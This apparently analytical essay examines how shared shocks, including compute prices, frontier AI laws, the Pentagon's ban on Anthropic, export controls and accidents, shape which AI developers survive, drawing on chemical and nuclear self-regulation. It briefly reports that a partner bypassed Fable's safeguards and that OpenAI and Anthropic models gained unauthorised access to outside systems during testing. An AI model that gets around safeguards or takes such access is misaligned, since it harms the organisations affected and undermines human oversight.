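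Jensen and colleagues also consider a developer that is careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising this developer helps if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. The subsidy may not help if the two disagree less or if any developer can cause a disaster.

A price rise that misses one developer acts much like a general price rise plus a subsidy to that developer. If long contracts shield a careful lab while its rival pays current prices, the careful lab gains an advantage, but the rival may test less. Judging the shock only by the careful lab's market share would miss any reduction in the rival's testing and make the shock look good for safety.

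The model assumes that compute is the only input, so a developer can't replace expensive automated tests with more staff. It counts only the losses from a disaster that developers themselves bear. The prize for winning is fixed, which affects the result about very large subsidies. If a developer also gains from building better models sooner, it may use some of its cheap compute to go faster, even with no serious rival.

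### Which safety practices use compute

Testing a model means running it, often thousands of times. An automated test such as Petri also runs two other models. The cost of testing depends mostly on how many models a developer releases and how thoroughly it tests each one.

Monitoring costs grow with sales. If a developer has a smaller model read every conversation for signs of misuse, doubling the number of conversations roughly doubles the monitoring. The developer can save compute by using a cheaper monitor or checking only a sample, and customers wouldn't notice either change.

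Safety research uses compute to train experimental models and study how they work. It may be the easiest of the three to postpone, since no release depends on it. Publishing a safety framework or protecting whistleblowers uses almost no compute, so a price rise gives developers no direct reason to do less of either.

Safety work can cost a developer much more than the market price of the compute it uses. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently want more compute than it has. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and brought in about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar spent. If extra capacity would bring in revenue at the same rate, using $1 million of compute for testing costs the company up to $6.8 million in sales. The true figure is probably lower, because partners take a share of the revenue and the next customer may be worth less than the average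 one.

The same shortage reduces what a developer loses by delaying training. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool, so chips that are not training a new model can serve customers. A developer short of compute might therefore find it easier to postpone a training run than to test a finished model further.

There is no direct evidence that developers cut safety work first when compute is scarce. Showing this would require figures for safety compute and other compute before and after a shortage. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides compute between training, research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, but the estimate doesn't separate safety research from work on making models more capable.

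The closest thing to evidence is an older case at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. His account shows that a safety team can run short despite a public promise. But he was describing his own team, and other teams may also have been short.

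## Working through a change in regulation

A new rule raises every developer's costs at once, much as a rise in compute prices does, but lawmakers can choose who pays. How much the rule costs a developer depends on the developer's size, how much of the required work it already does, and whether the law exempts it.

### How a fixed cost falls on different developers

Suppose complying with a new rule costs any developer $10 million a year in lawyers, testing staff and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 billion and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. The small firm might have to close, however safe its models are.

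Now suppose careful developers already do most of the required work, at a cost of $8 million a year, so the rule adds only $2 million to their costs:

| Added cost | Firm with $10 billion in revenue | Firm with $50 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $2 million (0.02%) | $2 million (4%) |
| Careless | $10 million (0.1%) | $10 million (20%) |

Among firms of the same size, the rule helps the careful one. Before the rule, the careful firm spent $8 million a year that its careless rival didn't, and now both spend $10 million. But the careful small firm's added cost, relative to revenue, is 40 times that of the careless large firm, so when firms differ this much in size, a fixed cost selects mainly for large firms.

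If the rule instead applies only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue, the small firms pay nothing, and the heaviest burden is 2% of revenue, which falls on a careless firm just over the threshold. The careful small firm still spends $8 million that its careless small rival saves, so the rule doesn't help careful newcomers compete with careless ones.

A threshold can also discourage growth. A firm with a 10% profit margin that grows from $490 million to $510 million in sales earns $2 million more, but must then spend up to $10 million on compliance. It would need about $100 million in extra sales to cover the full cost. The threshold is unlikely to deter a leading AI developer from growing, since Anthropic takes in $100 million in less than a day.

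### What four laws require

The table lists the main laws on frontier models that are in force or have a start date.

| Law | Who has the fullest duties | Start date | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
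| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | As in New York |

The three state laws follow one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a developer can reuse much of its compliance work across states. All three count affiliates' revenue toward the threshold, so a large company cannot avoid it by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary.

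Under the template, every developer with a model above the compute threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those above the revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. The laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an AI cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

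None of the three requires a state's approval before a release, so they cost developers money but cause little delay. Delay usually hurts developers more than the added expense does.

**California.** *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) notes that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore gives those developers little advantage over one another, but some advantage over any large rival that has to write a framework from scratch. The fines hardly change this, because Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

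The law also sets no minimum standard for a framework's safeguards. A developer must describe how it sets danger thresholds and what it does when a model crosses them, but it decides both itself. Since a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, one that promises a lot can be fined for more things than one that promises little.

A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta loosened their pause pledges. The law didn't prevent those changes, though with fines this small it probably didn't cause them either.

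A developer that already complies with California's SB 53 has little more to do in New York, so New York's law helps it mainly against large rivals that don't already comply. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. In both states the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer with good monitoring will find more incidents and have more to report than one that barely looks.

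Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that lawmakers replaced a test based on compute with the $500 million revenue test, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded lab could train a very capable model, use it internally and sell nothing, and the state would not require a safety framework from it. California's lawmakers acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

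New York and Illinois also make large developers share the cost of administering the laws. Both laws require "pro rata" shares but don't specify what the shares are proportional to. Equal shares would add another fixed cost, which would burden the smallest developers above the threshold most.

**Illinois.** SB 315's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the difference from the other two laws. A developer that already admits outside reviewers will spend less to comply than a rival that doesn't. The audit could also help the developer attract customers and recruits, who would have more than its own word to rely on.

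The size of the improvement depends on the auditors. The engrossed bill, a version printed before the final act, prohibits financial ties between developer and auditor and doesn't let payment depend on the findings. It also requires developers to publish the report, with redactions. But the developer chooses the auditor and could replace a strict one the following year, much as New York's drivers could switch to a more lenient garage. The audit also measures compliance mainly against the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass more easily.

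These laws will cover more developers as models grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Small firms will then be exempt mainly because of the revenue test.

**European Union.** The EU AI Act creates the strongest incentives of the four. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act helps developers that already do this work more than the state laws do, because their careless rivals must do more than publish a policy of their own choosing.

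The fines are also large enough to matter. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.2 billion, so the maximum fine in 2027, based on the previous year's turnover, would be at least $1 billion. If skipping the $40 million-a-year security measure from the earlier example broke the rules, the measure would pay for itself once the yearly chance of the maximum fine exceeded 4%. A single $1 million fine would not justify the measure even if it were certain. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, though, and the European Commission has to discover the violation first.

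The Act has no revenue threshold for these duties, so a small developer with a very large model has the same duties as Google. The maximum fine is also a larger share of turnover for small firms. A firm with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, while a firm with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, or 3%.

### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

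The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep newcomers out. Economists call this regulatory capture. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. He said the company was using fear to win regulation and blamed it for state rules that he believed were hurting start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

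A rule that requires what the leading companies already do costs them almost nothing, while every other company has to pay the full cost of complying. This advantage doesn't depend on bad faith, since a company can sincerely want a rule and also profit from it.

The first reply is that legislators can exempt newcomers, as the three states did. Under SB 53, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a framework, however capable its model is. Critics can answer that the exemption ends just as a newcomer becomes a serious competitor. At $500 million in revenue, a $10 million cost would be 2% of revenue, over a hundred times the 0.015% it would be for Anthropic. But that is unlikely to stop a fast-growing company, especially one that spends much more on compute.

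The second reply is that the advantage goes to careful firms of any size. A careful start-up has fewer practices to add than a careless one, and a large careless company has to catch up. But today's careful developers are mostly large, including the top three on the AI Safety Index. A rule that rewards their practices will therefore look the same whether its purpose is safety or protecting large firms from competition.

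The two differ in whether the required work reduces harm. If it does, the newcomer must now pay to protect other people, a cost it had previously avoided. If the rule merely makes newcomers copy the leaders' paperwork, it protects only the leaders. A rule can also be too specific and force a newcomer with a better safety method to pay for the old one as well.

On this test, the charge is weak against the state laws, because they exempt small firms from the most expensive duties and even the firms they target can comply cheaply. The charge is stronger against the EU Act, which has no such exemption, but the work it requires is also more likely to reduce harm.

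*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate faster. A prospectus warning is only weak evidence against the charge. The state laws apply to foreign developers whose models are available to people in those states, but collecting a fine from a company with no assets there could be difficult.

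### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

A government can also act against a single developer, which may have the opposite effect of a rule that applies to all developers. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not allow its model to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose.

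On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the designation required military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, so it went well beyond choosing another supplier.

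Anthropic sued in March. Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* lists the damage its executives described in court filings:

- They expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from the Defense Department.
- A partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which ended hopes of more than $100 million in sales.
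- Negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million ran into trouble.
- A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract and gave the dispute as its reason.
- More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

The executives estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. They were trying to persuade a judge that the harm was urgent, so they had reason to emphasise the worst outcomes. But the individual losses are specific, and several came from private customers that did not object to Anthropic's limits.

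Courts have since ruled both for and against the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In a separate case about a different legal power, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but that the ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

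Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, rather than collapsing as feared. Government contracts supply less than 1% of its revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*, and the expected loss of $150 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. Sales might still have grown faster without the ban, and their growth doesn't show what the original order would have done, because Judge Lin blocked that order within a month.

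### What a penalty for a safety position does to selection

Suppose two developers each earn $100 million before safety costs, and only the careful one spends $8 million on a safety practice. A shared rule makes both spend $10 million on it. Alternatively, the government objects to the practice and fines the careful developer $5 million.

| Government action | Careful developer earns | Careless developer earns | Careful developer's gain from dropping the practice |
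|---|---|---|---|
| None | $92 million | $100 million | $8 million |
| Shared rule, fully enforced | $90 million | $90 million | None, because dropping it is illegal |
| Penalty for the practice | $87 million | $100 million | $13 million |

The shared rule removes the careless developer's advantage, while the penalty increases it. A rival that sees a $5 million penalty may also abandon its own limits before the government objects to them, making the industry less careful through adaptation.

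This pressure is stronger on developers that depend more on government revenue. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon partly because it earned so little from government contracts. A developer that earned a fifth of its revenue from them would risk at least 20 times as large a share by taking the same position. Penalties like this one therefore discourage safety limits most among the government's main suppliers, whose models are the most likely to be used for surveillance or weapons.

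The Pentagon's best argument is that a buyer can refuse a product that doesn't do what it wants. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Lin agreed and objected only to the broad measures that went beyond such a refusal. Losing one customer is an ordinary cost of a developer's limits on use. If that customer can also make other companies leave, the developer may lose many times the value of the original contract.

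The appeals court's reasoning could be used against other developers if they fell out with the government, because they also train their models to refuse some requests. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use them to block military work. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

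Business Standard's *Anthropic tells judge billions of dollars at stake* reports that dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic, even though their employers might have gained its customers. They agreed with Anthropic that current AI can't safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting. Such support could make it harder for a rival to drop similar limits, because the rival might lose some of its researchers.

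### The June block on Mythos and Fable

The government's second action against Anthropic concerned a suspected weakness in the company's safeguards. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around those safeguards, giving Fable the abilities of Mythos.

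The order prohibited use by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, though its other models stayed available. The government let selected organisations use Mythos again from late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

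The direct loss was probably modest. The models returned 19 days after the order, and Anthropic took in about $2.4 billion in an average 19 days of the second quarter. If a tenth of that would have come from the two models, and no customer switched to another Claude model, the block cost about $240 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The loss of trust may have mattered more. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that similar actions could happen again and significantly harm its reputation. A business that builds a product on a new model has to consider that the model could suddenly become unavailable.

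Unlike the Pentagon's ban, this action penalised a possible safety failure, so it could in principle favour careful developers, but only if the government treated the same weakness the same way at every developer. Anthropic said the methods Amazon found were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. If so, Anthropic lost sales because someone had reported its weakness, even though its rivals were no safer.

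Besides restricting Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, supported extensive safety testing but said he didn't like the government "picking the customers". Case-by-case decisions like these reward good relations with officials as well as good safeguards, and a developer can't know in advance which safeguards will be enough.

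The block may also discourage outside testing. Amazon's discovery led to the loss of two products for almost three weeks. A developer that expects the same treatment has a reason to give partners less access before a release, or to stop them from sharing what they find. A published rule with a fixed period for repairing faults would give developers less reason to hide them.

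## Working through one developer's accident as a shock to all

Unlike a rise in compute prices or a new law, an accident starts at one developer. It becomes a shared shock when outsiders change how they treat the rest. Customers may stop trusting AI agents in general, legislators may write rules for every developer, and lenders and insurers may charge all of them more. The more these reactions hurt its rivals, the less the careless developer loses relative to them.

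### How one firm's accident reaches the others

Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody owns, such as a fishery. Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this commons exists only if outsiders can't judge each firm separately. All the firms then depend on the same trust, and any one of them can damage it.

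Outsiders may also treat firms alike because they have no practical alternative. The American government couldn't work out which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. In December 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Insurers then became reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, even one that posed no danger to the public.

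To measure the spread, Barnett and King collected 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal itself. They tracked the share prices of firms with chemical operations for five days after each accident. The firms responsible lost 1.0% of their expected value on average. The loss at other firms in the same line of business depended on the period:

| Period | Loss at other firms after an average accident |
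|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and the end of 1989 | about 1.1% |
| After the industry set up a joint safety programme, Responsible Care | negligible |

In the middle period, then, an accident cost each of these other firms about the same percentage of its value as it cost the average firm responsible over the whole two decades. The first figure, for the period before Bhopal, is shaky because it rests on only about 4% of the price observations. That share suggests three or four accidents, and hundreds of share prices after the same accident are not independent evidence.

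### Who pays for carelessness

Suppose three developers are the same size, and an accident at one of them makes customers withdraw business worth 90. A safety measure would cost that developer 4 a year and cut its yearly chance of an accident by ten percentage points.

| | Customers blame one developer and move to its rivals | Customers lose trust in all three equally |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an accident on the developer responsible | −90 | −30 |
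| Effect on each rival | +45 | −30 |
| Yearly value of the measure to the developer | 9 | 3 |
| Yearly value of the measure to each rival | −4.5 | 3 |

If customers can tell the developers apart, the developer buys the measure. If they can't, it would pay 4 to save itself 3, so it doesn't buy the measure, even though the measure would save the three developers 9 in total. The accident then also hurts all three equally, so the careless developer loses no ground to the careful ones. A careful developer with small reserves could even fail because of a rival's accident.

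In the first case, rivals profit from the accident and have no reason to help prevent it, but when they share the harm, they gain from preventing it. If each rival then contributes 1 to the cost of the measure, all three developers come out ahead. Sharing the harm also gives rivals a reason to inspect one another and punish carelessness.

Each rival would still prefer the other to pay for safety. This problem gets worse as the number of developers grows, because with ten equal developers, the one that caused an accident would bear only a tenth of the loss. AI has few frontier developers, which makes it easier for them to police one another.

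### Whether Responsible Care made chemical companies safer

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. In October 1989 the main trade association created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme's six codes contain more than 100 practices, but members assessed their own progress and did not need outside verification. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, quote a board member who called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, about a decade after the programme began, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

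King and Lenox tracked toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. When the programme began, its members polluted more than other firms of similar size in the same business, and they improved no faster afterwards. Some estimates showed them improving more slowly, but the difference was not significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. A firm could apparently benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required. Using data up to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

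Accident safety, by contrast, seems to have improved. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same two economists estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The larger estimate assumes that regulators' pressure over pollution pushed firms to join but didn't affect accidents in any other way. That assumption is debatable, since a firm under pressure might become more careful about everything.

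The two results fit together if members mainly policed what outsiders noticed. An explosion reaches the news and can lower every chemical firm's share price, while steady emissions rarely do either. King and Lenox warned that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by changing perceptions instead of fixing the problem. Barnett and King's results are also consistent with this. When the firm that had the accident belonged to the programme, other firms lost less, whether or not they were members themselves. Barnett and King credit better communication, such as plant tours before accidents and prompt information afterwards.

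The programme made third-party certification compulsory in 2005, which could have closed the gap between its promises and its members' behaviour. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no statistically significant effect on members' accidents. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, says that members are three times as safe for workers as the chemical industry overall. That comparison doesn't show how safe the same companies would be outside the programme.

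A similar programme for AI would probably do more to prevent embarrassing public failures than to improve work that outsiders don't see, such as guarding a model against theft.

### The nuclear operators' body

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their own plants. According to the institute's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), teams that include staff from other utilities visit each plant and score it against standards that often exceed the legal minimum. If a utility ignores the findings, the institute takes the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. The institute had never suspended a member by 2007, but suspension would make a plant hard to insure.

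The founding chairman explained why competitors accepted this: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged the body in its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

The operators' own figures show a large improvement:

| | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, as a share of the maximum | 63% | over 91% |
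| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant each year | 6 | none at most plants |
| Staff radiation dose and industrial accident rate | starting level | about a seventh of that level |

These figures can't isolate the body's effect, because every operator joined and there is no comparison group. Federal regulation and the ownership changes that Hausman studied may also have contributed. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports better evidence from outside the industry. The head of the federal nuclear regulator called the body's inspections far more intrusive than his own agency's, and a 1998 modelling study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

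King and Lenox, drawing on the work of Joseph Rees, suggest why the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body did better than Responsible Care. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator could punish a utility that ignored its peers. The industry body twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

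Operators also profited directly from safety. A plant running at 91% of its maximum instead of 63% generates about 44% more electricity. One of the body's executives told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

AI, like nuclear power, has few leading firms, but AI developers compete much more fiercely and their regulators are weaker. Newcomers are a problem in both industries. Of nine companies in a federal pilot for new reactors, only one had joined the nuclear body's programme for suppliers by April 2026, though some of the others said they might join later. An accident at any of the nine could damage the established utilities, which can't compel them to accept inspection. Leading AI developers would have the same difficulty with a careless start-up or the developer of an open model.

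### The 2026 incidents and what followed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached Hugging Face's systems during testing. The same month, Anthropic said a review of its own evaluations had found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Business Standard also refers to cyber incidents involving other frontier models.

When developers' risks are correlated, one developer's accident is evidence about the others. An outsider who trusted every developer less after July was partly responding to a fault the developers shared, so these disclosures differ from the usual case in which an innocent firm suffers for a rival's mistake.

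OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling and delayed parts of the work on its next model, Astra. A second reason was that early results suggested Astra might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Anthropic's training delay came much later, in November, and no specific incident prompted it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the industry. Technology leaders had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House the day before (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the July incident, so the disclosure can't have caused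 the inquiry, though it may have widened it.

Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that other AI companies were due to receive demands later. The inquiry is therefore shared, but the two best-known developers to disclose incidents face it first. Anthropic found its three cases by looking for them, so a developer that looked less hard might have avoided this attention.

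The FTC could also make accidents more expensive for the developers that cause them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested that developers should be liable for harm when their instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests result in hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. In the three-developer example, such liability would move some of the loss back to the developer responsible and make the safety measure more worthwhile.

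### Whether customers and investors told the developers apart

If customers had blamed OpenAI alone, its safer-looking rivals should have gained business after July. If they had lost trust in AI generally, sales should have weakened across the industry.

Neither effect is visible in the revenue figures. Anthropic, the obvious alternative for worried OpenAI customers, grew more slowly in the third quarter, which began in July, than in the second. Thezvi blamed the slowdown on Anthropic's products, so customers seem to have kept choosing by product quality even after OpenAI's accident. Revenue growth of 45% in three months doesn't look like a loss of trust in AI either.

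The comparison has two weaknesses. It lacks OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter, and after Anthropic's own disclosure, customers had no untainted leading developer to switch to. Long contracts could also delay any departures. Hindustan Times reported in September that developers of open models were winning business from both companies, but it attributed this to lower prices.

Share prices offer little evidence about July, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed then. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks as a group fell in mid-September. The fall came after the heads of the leading developers had called for a slowdown, so investors may have feared slower growth more than another accident.

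Investors still backed Anthropic. Its offer price in November valued it at roughly $1.1 trillion, almost three times its February valuation, though it had reportedly hoped for about $2 trillion. Safety fears could account for part of the shortfall, but so could slower growth and a return to operating losses. Altman said in September that safety concerns made it a bad time for OpenAI to list that year, but Hindustan Times points out that the company had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready.

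The public seems to have judged the industry as a whole. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These views could lead to rules for every developer, so political damage may spread across the industry even while customers keep buying.

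### Two readings of the September agreement

On 12 September Amodei called for developers to slow improvements in AI when safeguards can't keep up. Within a day Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly supported him. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. But the four men didn't set a common pace, and none of them would face a penalty for failing to slow down.

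The case for genuine restraint begins with the evidence the developers had. Amodei said that he saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently on their own, but that things were now "totally different". Each developer also had reason to fear its rivals' accidents. Business Standard reports that Musk wanted competitors to review one another's models before release, while Hassabis had proposed an industry body that would test models and could coordinate a slowdown. Both ideas resemble the nuclear operators' solution. The timing was also awkward for a sales pitch, because Anthropic was about to offer its shares to the public.

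Martin thinks the companies believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which case even sincere statements aren't enough to slow them down. Amodei asked for a legal waiver so that discussions between the companies wouldn't break antitrust law. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said his company could act on safety without waiting for a waiver.

From a commercial point of view, a slowdown would suit the leading developers. Hindustan Times argues that a slowdown would hardly reduce Anthropic's revenue, because its models are already good enough for most business customers, and could help the company if the makers of cheap open models had to slow down too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Amodei's plan includes strict limits on chip exports, which would hold back foreign competitors. A joint slowdown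 could also save money, because a developer can more safely cut its heavy spending on training and research if its rivals do the same.

Commercial interest would explain why the leaders want everyone to slow down, but it doesn't show that their fears are false, since utilities also profited from safer reactors. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, challenged companies worried about the pace to slow down by themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have each done so briefly, at some loss and without waiting for the other.

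The scope of a slowdown would be more revealing than its supporters' motives. A pact to protect profits could limit new releases without restricting internal research. Such a pact would do little to prevent accidents like the one in July, which happened during a test with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. Amodei's plan does address work inside the companies, through a possible "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. But he calls for that limit in an international agreement, and ranks it among the hardest parts to achieve.

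## Judging when survival says little about quality

A developer's survival is evidence that it is good only if good developers survive more often than bad ones. If good developers have a 90% chance of lasting five years and bad ones have an 80% chance, survival multiplies the odds that a developer is good by 90/80, or 1.125. An observer who started with even odds should then believe there is about a 53% chance that the developer is good. Several conditions can push this multiplier towards 1, where survival is no evidence either way. Others, such as a shared shock that hits good developers harder, can push it below 1.

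### Rare accidents

Suppose a careful lab has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless lab has a 3% chance. The chance that both have clean records after five years is 0.99⁵ × 0.97⁵, or about 82%, so customers and investors usually could not tell the two labs apart by their accident records.

Each clean year multiplies the odds that a lab is the careful one by only 0.99/0.97, or 1.021. Five clean years turn even odds into a 52.5% chance. The number of clean years needed to multiply the odds by ten is

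ln 10 / ln(0.99/0.97) ≈ 113

If the yearly chances are 0.1% and 0.3%, it takes about 1,150 years. No lab's risk stays constant for anything like that long. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so even a five-year record would mostly cover models that few customers still use.

One accident triples the odds that a lab is careless, which is enough to offset the evidence from about 54 years without one. Still, if exactly one of the two labs has an accident within five years, there is about a 24% chance that it is the careful one.

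Accidents remove careless labs as slowly as they expose them. Suppose half of a large group of labs are careful at the start, and every accident closes the lab responsible. After five years, 52.5% of the remaining labs are careful. Careless labs can cancel this effect by growing about 2% a year faster than careful ones, which they might manage by skipping some tests.

An observer can judge how much a clean record means by estimating how likely a careless lab would be to have one. In this example, a careless lab would have an 86% chance of a clean record over five years, so the record is very weak evidence that the lab is careful.

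Minor incidents are more useful because they happen more often. If they are 100 times as common as serious accidents, the careful lab has one a year on average and the careless lab has three. About two and a half years of reports would then typically shift the odds tenfold. This works only if both labs look equally hard for incidents and if whatever prevents minor incidents also prevents serious ones. The records of American nuclear reactors could not show that the second condition holds.

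### Luck that lasts

With few developers, chance alone can look like selection. Suppose three of six developers are careful, and three of the six fail at random. The careful ones will be a majority of the survivors half the time, and all three survivors will be careful one time in twenty.

More developers and more time usually make selection more reliable, but not always. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, showed that the average skill of surviving firms can rise at first and later fall. Their basic model works like this:

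1. There are 50 firms. Each has a skill of 0 or 1, with equal probability.
2. A firm's performance is its skill plus its luck, and its luck stays the same for as long as it exists.
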